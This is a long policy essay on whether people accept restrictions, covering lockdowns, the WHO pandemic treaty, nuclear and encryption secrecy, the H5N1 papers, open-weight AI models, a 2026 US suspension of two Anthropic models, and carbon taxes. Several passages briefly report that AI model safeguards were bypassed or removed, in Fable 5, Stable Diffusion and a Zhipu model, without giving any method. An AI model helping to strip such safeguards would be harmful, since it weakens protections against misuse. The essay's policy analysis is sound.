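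Trust in government did seem to matter early in the pandemic. The economists Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov found in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19* (2020) that Europeans cut unnecessary journeys more in regions where people trusted politicians. Liam Wright, Andrew Steptoe and Daisy Fancourt followed about 51,000 British adults through the spring of 2020. When people's confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic rose, so did their reported compliance. The Petherick study measured trust from surveys taken before the pandemic, so it could not detect such changes. A reputation for competence may help a government at first, but the government can lose that advantage in a few days.

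In May 2020, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, had driven about 260 miles from London to Durham during the lockdown with his wife, who had been ill, and their child. He said he had acted reasonably, and he kept his job. In *The Cummings Effect* (2020), Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright report that confidence in the government fell sharply in England within days. They found no comparable fall in Scotland or Wales, where people had seen the same news but were rating their own governments. This is good evidence that the scandal damaged trust. The scandal's effect on behaviour is harder to isolate, because England was relaxing its rules at about the same time.

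Kristina Murphy and colleagues surveyed 1,595 Australians in 2020 and found that a sense of duty to support the authorities predicted compliance better than self-interest did. This fits Tyler's theory, though a single survey cannot show whether the sense of duty came before the compliance. Christina Atchison and colleagues surveyed people in Britain in March 2020 and found that they were generally willing to isolate themselves, but that those with low incomes were much less able to isolate or work from home. Some people who broke the rules may therefore have accepted them but been unable to afford to follow them.

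Acceptance and compliance also differed in other ways. On average, British people still supported the measures during the first year, although less strongly, while surveys in Australian, British and American cities found that compliance was falling. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* concludes that governments need to do more than win support for a rule if they want people to follow it.

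### How much was voluntary

Denmark and Sweden offer the best comparison of compulsion with advice. The two countries have similar societies, and the coronavirus reached them at about the same time. In March 2020 Denmark closed schools, restaurants and many shops, while Sweden banned large gatherings but mostly relied on recommendations. Adam Sheridan and colleagues studied the bank records of about 860,000 people and found that spending fell by around 25 per cent in Sweden and 29 per cent in Denmark. If spending is a fair guide to activity, Denmark's legal restrictions accounted for only about a seventh of the fall there.

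American evidence is similar. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2021), used phone records of visits to more than two million businesses to compare neighbouring areas with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal orders explained only 7 of those points. Most people were already staying away out of fear of the virus or to protect others.

The orders may still have been worthwhile. By the end of June 2020, Sweden had about five times as many Covid-19 deaths per person as Denmark. Other differences contributed, including outbreaks in Swedish care homes, but an infection that spreads from person to person can turn a small difference in behaviour into a large difference in deaths. The Danish rules also had the most effect on young adults, who had the least reason to fear the disease and so the least reason to limit their movement voluntarily.

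Forcing people to follow a rule can also make them less willing to follow it. Petherick and colleagues cite a German study from near the end of the first lockdown, in which significantly more people were willing to limit their contacts if the government asked them to than if it forced them. The Germans who trusted other people most were also the most averse to control.

China relied much more on force. In the spring of 2022, officials confined most of Shanghai's 25 million residents to their homes for about two months, using guards and barriers to keep them there. Compliance was high, but under such enforcement it was weak evidence that people accepted the rules. That November, ten people died in a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue, which officials denied. Protests followed in several cities, and on December 7 the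 government dropped most of its restrictions. The protests were one reason, and another was that the Omicron variant was spreading too fast for the policy to contain. The system had depended on enforcement, and it ended within weeks, before enough elderly people had received booster vaccinations. Researchers estimate that well over a million people died in the wave that followed.

### The backlash against the World Health Organization

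National and local governments ordered the lockdowns, but people later directed much of their anger at the World Health Organization (WHO), which had no power to order anything. Its advice was not especially restrictive. Early in 2020 it recommended against travel bans, which dozens of governments imposed anyway.

In December 2021 the WHO's member states agreed to negotiate a treaty on future pandemics. Opponents in many countries warned that it would let the organization impose lockdowns and vaccination. More than 150,000 people signed a petition asking the British government to hold a referendum before joining the treaty. In March 2023 Elon Musk wrote that countries should not cede authority to the WHO, and its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that they were not.

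The fear had some basis. In separate talks on the International Health Regulations, which already bind nearly every country, some governments had proposed making the WHO's emergency recommendations compulsory, but the version member states adopted in June 2024 left this out. Gript, a conservative Irish news site, reports that negotiators also removed contested wording from drafts of the pandemic treaty after criticism from member states and lawyers.

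By 2024 the drafts explicitly ruled out the powers that people feared. The final text (WHO 2025), which WHO members adopted on May 20, 2025, does so in Article 22. Nothing in the agreement gives the WHO's secretariat "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. The secretariat cannot require a government to ban or admit travellers, make vaccination compulsory or impose a lockdown. The mechanism for overseeing the agreement must be "non-punitive" and may make only non-binding recommendations. Article 16 calls on governments to study what strengthens or weakens trust and compliance with public health measures.

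No country voted against the agreement in committee, but 11 abstained. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part. Two months later it rejected the amended Regulations as a threat to its sovereignty, though they, like the agreement, contained no power to order lockdowns. The agreement is still not in force because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them. According to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), countries now aim to present the annex in May 2027.

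Article 22 protects governments from the WHO but leaves them free to order another lockdown. It therefore addresses complaints about who decides on such limits, but not complaints about the limits themselves. Anyone drafting a treaty on AI or biology should expect demands for similar protection, even if the treaty would place no limits on ordinary people. Meeting these demands need not rule out strong inspection, since international inspectors check nuclear plants without having any say over where the public may go.

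### Travel limits on people with dangerous knowledge

A few people have faced limits on movement for much longer than any lockdown lasted, because of what they know. Governments have some reason to worry about them, since guarding uranium does not stop someone from carrying away the knowledge of how to enrich it. In 1950 Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist in Britain's atomic programme, took his family on holiday and disappeared with them into the Soviet Union. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges home from the Netherlands, and he later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

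The danger of such limits is that governments can use secrecy as an excuse to punish critics. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, lost his access to secret work in 1968 after he called for political freedom. In 1975 the Soviet government cited his knowledge of secrets when it refused to let him collect the Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo. He did not travel to the West until 1988. In Israel, the nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu served 18 years in prison for revealing details of the country's weapons programme to a British newspaper. Since his release in 2004, the government has repeatedly renewed a ban on his leaving the country, although he last worked at the nuclear site in 1985. A formally temporary limit can last for decades if it affects too few people to influence elections.

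Americans with security clearances also have to report private trips abroad and usually need approval for them. But they expressly agreed to this in return for access to secrets, and they can leave the job.

China has extended such controls to AI specialists in private companies, who did not join a weapons programme. In early 2025, officials began telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Timsina (2025) reports in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* that officials feared the travellers might reveal confidential information or be arrested and used as bargaining chips. At that stage, local officials had issued a warning, not a formal ban (GZERO Media, 2025).

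The limits became firmer in 2026, according to news reports that all rely on unnamed sources. 吳 (2026) reports in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that by May some senior AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad. China had long applied similar rules to nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state companies. On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the requirement to the husbands, wives and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, also for Newtalk, writes that this is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted specialist's family, but that officials plan to add more people over time.

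China has also published regulations, which took effect on September 15, that let the government stop citizens from leaving if they break rules on exporting technology and may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who warns that such terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". Read narrowly, the regulations cover people who have broken a rule, whereas the reported approval system covers people accused of nothing, and now their children. A specialist under that system depends on an official's permission for every family holiday, which is domination in Pettit's sense.

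China restricts specialists from leaving the country to keep its technology from rivals, not to prevent a catastrophe, and no poll shows what the affected specialists think. But governments could adopt the same measures to enforce a halt to AI research, since researchers could otherwise move to a country outside the agreement. The measures might fail. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg suggested that ambitious Chinese specialists may leave early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict.

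### How far the pandemic is a guide to technology controls

People who stayed at home in 2020 lowered their own risk of falling ill, which helps to explain why so much of the change happened without legal orders. By contrast, an AI engineer who gives up research gains hardly any safety if other laboratories continue. The closest parallel in the pandemic is the young Danes who faced little personal risk, and the law made the most difference to them. A technology control would therefore probably need far more enforcement than the lockdowns did.

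The threat was also visible, since governments published daily death counts and many people knew someone who had been in hospital. By contrast, nobody would see the disasters that a control on engineered germs prevented. This could be the greatest obstacle to keeping support for it, especially after several years without a disaster.

People expected the lockdowns to end, and most did, whether or not governments kept the powers they had used to impose them. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades. The German experiment on lockdown length suggests that the public would find such a long halt hard to accept, but the comparison fits some controls better than others. A ban on training large models would require no daily effort from most people, so fatigue would mainly affect the researchers who had lost their work.

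During the pandemic, people could often name the parent or neighbour they were protecting, and they could see whether others were wearing masks. The public can't see whether a laboratory on another continent has stopped its experiments, so the evidence on trust in strangers suggests that published inspection results would matter more than appeals to trust the government.

The rise in mask wearing suggests that a program reporting which AI models people ran on their phones could be much easier to sustain than a lockdown, because it would barely affect their daily lives and they might soon forget it was there. That is uncomfortable, since the program would leave people more vulnerable to whoever received the reports than a lockdown would.

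## How controls on scientific and technical information have fared

Governments can rarely justify a ban on publishing a scientific result as openly as a stay-at-home order, for which they can release the number of deaths that led to it. A full explanation of the ban could itself be an information hazard. The public therefore has to trust the officials behind the ban, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether those officials have other reasons for secrecy, such as hiding a mistake or silencing a critic.

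Leo Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, tried to keep real nuclear research secret. In January 1939 physicists learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee then in New York, saw that if each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, Nazi Germany might be able to build a bomb. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was investigating the same question, and suggested that physicists might keep such results to themselves. In New York he argued with Enrico Fermi, who disliked the idea but agreed to delay his own papers. Joliot-Curie's team nonetheless reported in *Nature* in April that each split released an average of 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). By the end of the month, two groups of German scientists had written to their government about the uses of uranium.

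Szilard needed only a few dozen people to cooperate, all of whom could understand his reasons, and he still failed. Levi's idea of contingent consent helps to explain why. A physicist who kept quiet while others published would lose the credit for a discovery and protect nobody. Cooperation improved in 1940, after war began in Europe, and American physicists set up a committee to hold back papers on fission. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded from this that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too.

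### Atomic secrecy and the *Progressive* case

After the war, the US Congress made atomic secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power, unless officials chose to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the law covers an idea from the moment somebody has it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. The maximum penalty was death for anyone who passed on such information with intent to harm the United States.

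Most Americans accepted this. Polls just after the war found large majorities in favour of keeping the bomb secret, and hardly anyone outside the weapons programme had a use for the information. The law most affected government scientists and contractors, who had agreed to secrecy when they took the job. Some scientists objected, with some reason, that the law would slow research without stopping other countries. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already given the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Britain had been America's wartime partner, and it tested its own bomb in 1952 even though the law had cut it off from American results.

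Governments kept weapon designs secret long after they began sharing reactor data. Power companies needed reactor data, so in 1954 Congress gave private firms access to much of it, and in 1955 governments exchanged a great deal more at a conference in Geneva.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, challenged the secrecy rules on nuclear weapons. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced together roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from encyclopedias, interviews and factory tours. He wanted to show that secrecy hindered public debate about nuclear weapons more than it hindered their spread. When the magazine sent part of his article to the Department of Energy to check, the government went to court, and in March Judge Robert Warren banned publication.

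Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would violate the magazine's freedom of speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. By this reasoning, almost any probability of nuclear war would justify the ban, so the decision depended on whether the article made war more likely. The experts disagreed. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, supported the government. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory, thought a competent scientist could already find the main ideas in public sources. The editors could not read some of the evidence against them because they had refused security clearances that would have stopped them from discussing it.

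A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with information similar to that in *The Progressive*'s article on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. On September 16, a Madison newspaper printed a letter describing much the same design by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. There is no sign that the article helped any country. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so anyone who wanted to use the article would still have had to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, and the controls on those materials made the failure of secrecy much less dangerous.

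The government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret from the moment they exist. The law is still in force.

### The cryptography disputes of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government classed strong encryption software as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and the police worried that criminals would use encryption to defeat wiretaps.

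The government readily gave permission to export mass-market software only if its encryption key was no longer than 40 bits. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, and a computer testing a million a second would try them all in about 13 days. Trying every 128-bit key, a length American companies could sell at home, would take 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as long. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle computers to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days.

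The encryption rules formally applied only to exporters, but they affected almost everyone who used the internet. Foreign customers got weak encryption, and some American companies also sold it at home to avoid maintaining two products. Shoppers needed encryption to send their card numbers safely. American software firms complained that they would lose customers to foreign competitors, so they had a financial reason to join civil liberties groups in opposing the rules.

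In 1993 the government offered a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authorization could obtain both halves. Using the chip was voluntary. The encryption method was secret, so the government invited five outside experts to examine it, and they found no serious weakness. This did not satisfy critics, because the government had chosen the experts and nobody else could check their work. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, discovered that users could disable the part of the system that gave police access. The experts had not covered that part in their report, which dealt only with the encryption method.

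A *Time*/CNN poll that year found that two-thirds of Americans thought protecting the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving wiretaps. When interviewers told them about the Clipper chip, 80 per cent opposed it. The result fits the later polls in which Americans accepted monitoring of suspects but not of "ordinary Americans". The chip, which hardly anyone bought, would have put a means of eavesdropping in ordinary people's telephones, even though the police would have used it on only a few of them.

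Daniel J. Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need a licence, as an arms dealer would. He sued in 1995, arguing that computer code is a form of speech. The government's position was already hard to defend, because the rules let people export a printed book of encryption code but required a licence to export the same code on a disk. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The judges objected that officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason and that no court would promptly review the refusal. In Pettit's terms, programmers were at the officials' mercy even if the officials usually granted the licence.

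The court later agreed to rehear the case, but before the rehearing the government gave up most of the controls. From January 2000 companies could export strong encryption in ordinary products after a single review. An independent study from 1996 had helped lead to this change. In it, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages for the police and intelligence agencies. Most of the committee's members had received secret briefings, and they reported that the public could debate the issue properly without the secret material. The secret evidence had made little difference to these outsiders, although officials often say that critics would agree with them if they knew what the government knows.

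The police were right that criminals would use encryption, and they still complain about it. But society could tolerate that harm and respond to it over time, so the episode is a poor guide to information that could kill millions of people. The controls also caused harm. In 2015, 15 years after the rules had changed, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that attackers could exploit this to read supposedly secure traffic.

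### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, doctors knew of nearly 600 people who had been infected with the bird flu virus H5N1, and about 60 per cent of them had died. The virus rarely spread from one person to another. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced an altered version that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both researchers had American government funding and wanted to publish their work.

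In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods and the exact mutations. It feared somebody might use them to start a pandemic. The request had no legal force and directly affected only two laboratories and two journals. Fouchier and many other flu researchers objected that health workers needed to know the mutations to recognize a dangerous virus in poultry. Others thought nobody should have done the experiments.

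The board wanted the journals to give the full papers to scientists with a good reason to see them, but nobody could work out how. Someone would have had to decide who qualified in every country with bird flu, and those countries had supplied many of the samples that such research depended on. The details were unlikely to stay secret for long, because hundreds of researchers might have needed them. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists, recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay.

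In March the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its decision, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier had explained that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, contrary to many news reports. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publication, complained that the meeting had been one-sided and relied on experts with an interest in the result. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

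This review was more independent than any that either side in the *Progressive* case received, because the board's members could read the papers and did not work for the laboratories. It still left the decision to specialists, although everybody would have borne the risk of a pandemic. Cremer and Kemp criticize research on catastrophic risk for the same reason.

Controls on the experiments proved easier to maintain than controls on the results. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The US government later suspended new funding for some such experiments from 2014 to 2017. A funding agency can stop an experiment before it produces a result that a student, a reviewer or a conference audience could pass on.

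### AI models that anyone can download

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe the problem in the cryptography disputes as an unfavourable "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction reduces legitimate use more than misuse. They think limits on AI capabilities are justified if the possible harm is great, other measures are not enough and the limit can be narrow. They believe limits on scientific ideas are likely to be too blunt, though sometimes still worthwhile. They point out that controls on chemical weapons mostly restrict the chemicals rather than information about their toxicity.

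A company that runs a model on its own computers can check who is using it and refuse dangerous requests. It gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights. Anderljung and Hazell note that anyone could turn off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights. The report compares these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks. Models are harder to remove because a user can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. The report also describes how quickly a dangerous ability can spread.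 In April, Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By September, the Chinese company Zhipu had published the weights of a model with comparable skill at breaking into computers, and its safeguards could be removed with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Withholding the American model therefore gave defenders about five months to prepare.

American businesses already depend on Chinese open-weight models for everyday work. Airbnb uses them to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and the delivery company DoorDash estimates that it would need six months to replace one of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so a government could not find the users by tracing payments. The committees warned that removing the models later would take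 years and cost taxpayers billions, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

The committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and want American developers to offer an alternative that is as cheap and adaptable. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees examined whether American businesses are being forced to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. Their approach takes account of the commercial need that helped to defeat the encryption controls. But an American model with downloadable weights would be just as hard to recall if it proved dangerous, so the plan would reduce dependence on China but do little about misuse.

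### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government had acted much more abruptly on June 12, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not quickly separate its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

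The two models were the same system, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week and had given Mythos 5 to a limited group. The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards and find flaws in software. It replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business the company had responded recklessly to the government's concerns and damaged the government's trust. The public had no way to decide which account was right.

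Anthropic objected to the lack of a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but did not deny that governments should be able to block unsafe models. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), President Trump had signed an order only ten days earlier creating a voluntary system for vetting advanced models before release. An AI company has an obvious interest in resisting recalls, but the judges in Bernstein's case had made much the same complaint about officials' discretion over encryption.

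On June 26 the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew all the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and tell it about malicious activity. At the government's request, OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he approved of safety testing but not of "the government picking the customers".

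In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, international relations researcher Muhammad Amir cites the order as evidence that governments can no longer halt AI. He writes that rival systems could already do what had worried the government, and that knowledge cannot be "uninvented" once it has spread. But the claim about rival systems comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back in use. The order also partly worked, because two models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled and were unavailable within hours. No government could have done that to the Zhipu model. The episode therefore supports Amir's argument much more strongly for downloadable models than for AI in general.

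### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They chose not to say which encryption methods were weak, how they had found the weaknesses or exactly when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newest American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

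Partial warnings had gone badly in the days before the statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a series of announcements that left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was. On November 30 Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on the new standards, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to those standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, while shares in security companies rose. A US official eventually told the public that they did not need to hoard food.

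Someone who heard all this could not check any of it, and had reason to distrust the NSA, because documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that it had deliberately weakened an encryption standard. But people could follow its advice in December 2026 without believing the warning. Governments and companies already planned to adopt the new standards because of quantum computers, so an organization that moved early would have lost little if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Asking people to accept surveillance on the basis of a secret claim would be much harder to justify, because they would have given up their privacy for nothing if the claim turned out to be false.

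Anthropic defends looking for such weaknesses by saying that early discovery gives defenders time. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Withholding the methods still makes sense if they only have to stay secret until the most important systems have changed over. Both companies aim to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They may not have long, because two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months and a third could do the same.

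The statement also limits what other people can do. Both companies are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Some honest cryptographers will find the models less helpful, because they test systems by attacking them.

### What made secrecy acceptable to people

| Information | Who had to do without it | Civilian uses | What happened |
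|---|---|---|---|
| Design of nuclear weapons | Almost nobody with a use for it | Hardly any | Still secret after 80 years |
| Data on nuclear reactors | Power companies | Electricity | Mostly released in 1954–55 |
| Strong encryption | Foreign customers and many Americans | Shopping, banking, private messages | Controls mostly ended in 2000 |
| Methods in the H5N1 papers | Flu researchers and health agencies | Monitoring outbreaks | Published within six months |
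| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customers | Programming and office work | Restored after less than three weeks |
| Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI | Outside cryptographers | Testing and repairing systems | Still secret on December 5, 2026 |

The two nuclear cases are the easiest to compare, because the same law covered both in the same country at the same time. Secrecy lasted for information that was useful only for weapons, but was relaxed for information that companies could use to make electricity. It is harder to tell whether the number of people affected also mattered, since information with civilian uses is useful to many people. The H5N1 dispute suggests that affecting few people is not enough to make a control last. Only a few hundred researchers wanted the details, but they were organized, they had a good reason, and the government needed their cooperation.

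The survival of secrecy rules is also weak evidence that the public accepts them. The United States keeps more than 5,000 inventions secret through orders issued under a 1951 patent law. Most Americans have never heard of the law. They do not protest against it, but nobody has asked them whether they accept it. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that governments might use similar orders for AI discoveries that could cause severe harm. Such orders would probably meet little public resistance, because few people would know about them.

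Independent review did not reliably make people accept secrecy. The National Research Council's committee recommended looser controls, and the biosecurity board eventually recommended publication. A government that wants to keep a secret therefore has some reason to avoid outside review. But a review that supports secrecy should reassure people only if it could have ended that secrecy. The five experts who approved the Clipper chip's encryption persuaded few critics, partly because the government had chosen them and limited what they examined.

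An end date helps only if somebody has to justify an extension. Patent secrecy orders expire after a year unless renewed, but officials renew most of them. The two AI companies have not said when they will publish their methods, though they could reasonably do so once the world's important systems have switched to new encryption. Even then, publication could help spies read encrypted messages they had recorded years earlier.

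For other dangers, there may never be a safe date to release the information. Instructions for making a new virus would stay dangerous until people had vaccines or other protection against it, which might take decades. The secrecy would have to outlast the officials who imposed it and the scientists who understood the reason for it. Their successors would have to keep a secret that they could not fully explain to the public and perhaps no longer understood themselves.

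## Why limits on economic expansion meet resistance

Most people would not notice any loss from keeping a bomb design secret. A limit on economic expansion takes away something people expected to have, such as a job, a cheap journey or a new factory nearby, and the losers usually know who they are. The benefit is spread thinly over everyone else. Suppose a rule costs 1,000 workers $50,000 each and is worth 50 cents to each of 300 million other people. Its total benefit is three times its total cost, but the workers will organize against it and hardly anyone will campaign for 50 cents. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

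The imbalance is greater when the people who would benefit are not yet born, which is why Heilbroner doubted that voters would accept such limits. Growth limits also raise a problem of fairness, because a rule that holds everyone at their current level of wealth lets rich people keep what they have while poor people lose the chance to get it.

Climate policy is the best available test, since governments have spent more than 30 years trying to restrain fossil fuel use, which nearly every economy depends on. Most of their measures limit emissions rather than growth itself, so they are easier to accept than a direct limit on growth would be.

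### What people want from a climate policy

*Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries, which together produce 72 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. At least three-quarters of respondents in every country called climate change an important problem, but they agreed much less about what to do. In the 12 high-income countries, an average of 58 per cent supported a programme of green infrastructure paid for by public debt, 43 per cent supported a ban on combustion-engine cars, and 37 per cent supported a carbon tax that returned its revenue to everyone in equal cash payments.

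The survey also asked people what they thought each policy would do. Beliefs about whether the policies would reduce emissions and pollution accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in support. Whether respondents expected their own household to lose from the policies accounted for 15 per cent, and whether they expected poor people to lose accounted for 8 per cent. Worry about climate change accounted for only about 4 per cent, partly because most people were worried whether or not they liked the policies.

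These are correlations, and someone who dislikes a tax may justify opposing it by saying it won't work. The researchers therefore showed videos to randomly chosen respondents. A video about the damage climate change would do in their own country made people more willing to sign a petition or donate money, but barely changed their views on policy. Another video explained how three policies worked and who would gain from them. It raised support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico, typically by about a quarter of its starting level.

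A campaign that only warns people about superintelligence might likewise collect many signatures without winning support for any particular limit. Alsan and colleagues did find that new information changed how much restriction people would accept during the pandemic. But the virus was new, whereas people had been hearing about climate change for decades. For now, AI may be more like the virus in this respect.

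The effect of explanations can also be temporary. *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation* (Fang and Innocenti) reports an American experiment with 2,688 people in which videos raised support for a carbon tax at first, but the gain faded within several months. Combining two videos, one explaining the tax and the other correcting mistaken beliefs about how much other people supported climate action, had a more lasting effect and reduced strong opposition by more than 20 per cent. This fits Levi's idea of contingent consent.

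Resistance also depends on the form a limit takes. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Study Shows Why People Dislike Carbon Taxes* attributes the dislike partly to visibility, because people notice a fuel tax more easily than the cost of an efficiency standard. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that Europeans preferred banning combustion-engine cars to fining people who bought them, possibly because rich buyers can just pay the fine. A cap on computing power that let companies buy extra permits might meet the same objection, even if economists considered it efficient.

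### Why French people rejected a tax that would have paid most of them

France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 at €7 a tonne. By 2018 the rate was €44.60, and the government planned to reach €86.20 by 2022. In November 2018 protesters in yellow vests began blocking roads, and the government abandoned the increases.

A few months later, Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, tested a version that should have been much easier to accept. They asked more than 3,000 people about a tax of €50 a tonne that would add 11 cents to a litre of petrol and pay every adult €110 a year. A couple would receive €220, enough to cover the tax on 2,000 litres. Leaving heating aside, they would gain money unless they drove more than about 30,000 kilometres a year.

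Douenne and Fabre estimated from household budget data that 70 per cent of households would gain from the policy. Only 14 per cent of respondents expected to gain, 10 per cent approved of the policy, and 17 per cent thought it would be effective against pollution and climate change.

Opposition to the tax and pessimism about it reinforced each other. People who disliked the tax tended to dismiss good news about it and believe bad news. To separate cause from effect, Douenne and Fabre randomly assigned people versions of the tax that paid only the poorest 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent. Someone just above the poorest third might see a version that paid them or one that did not. Comparing such people, they estimated that being convinced of a personal gain made someone 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax. Being convinced that it would reduce emissions made someone about 40 points more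 likely to support it.

The respondents were wrong about the arithmetic but had some reason to be suspicious. They were certain to pay the tax, but a later government could keep the revenue and cancel the payments. Douenne and Fabre think that earlier reforms people saw as unfair had made them pessimistic about a fair reform. Three in ten households would also in fact have lost money. In a separate article, Douenne warns that such a tax can affect households with similar incomes unevenly. A family with an oil boiler and no bus service, for example, could lose more than others with the same income.

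The figure of 10 per cent also comes from a time of unusual public anger. In other French surveys, before and after the protests, about half of respondents accepted some increase in the tax. Still, a government that promised to compensate people for the jobs or cheaper services they lost through a limit on AI should expect similar disbelief. It would probably do better to start paying people before the limit took effect.

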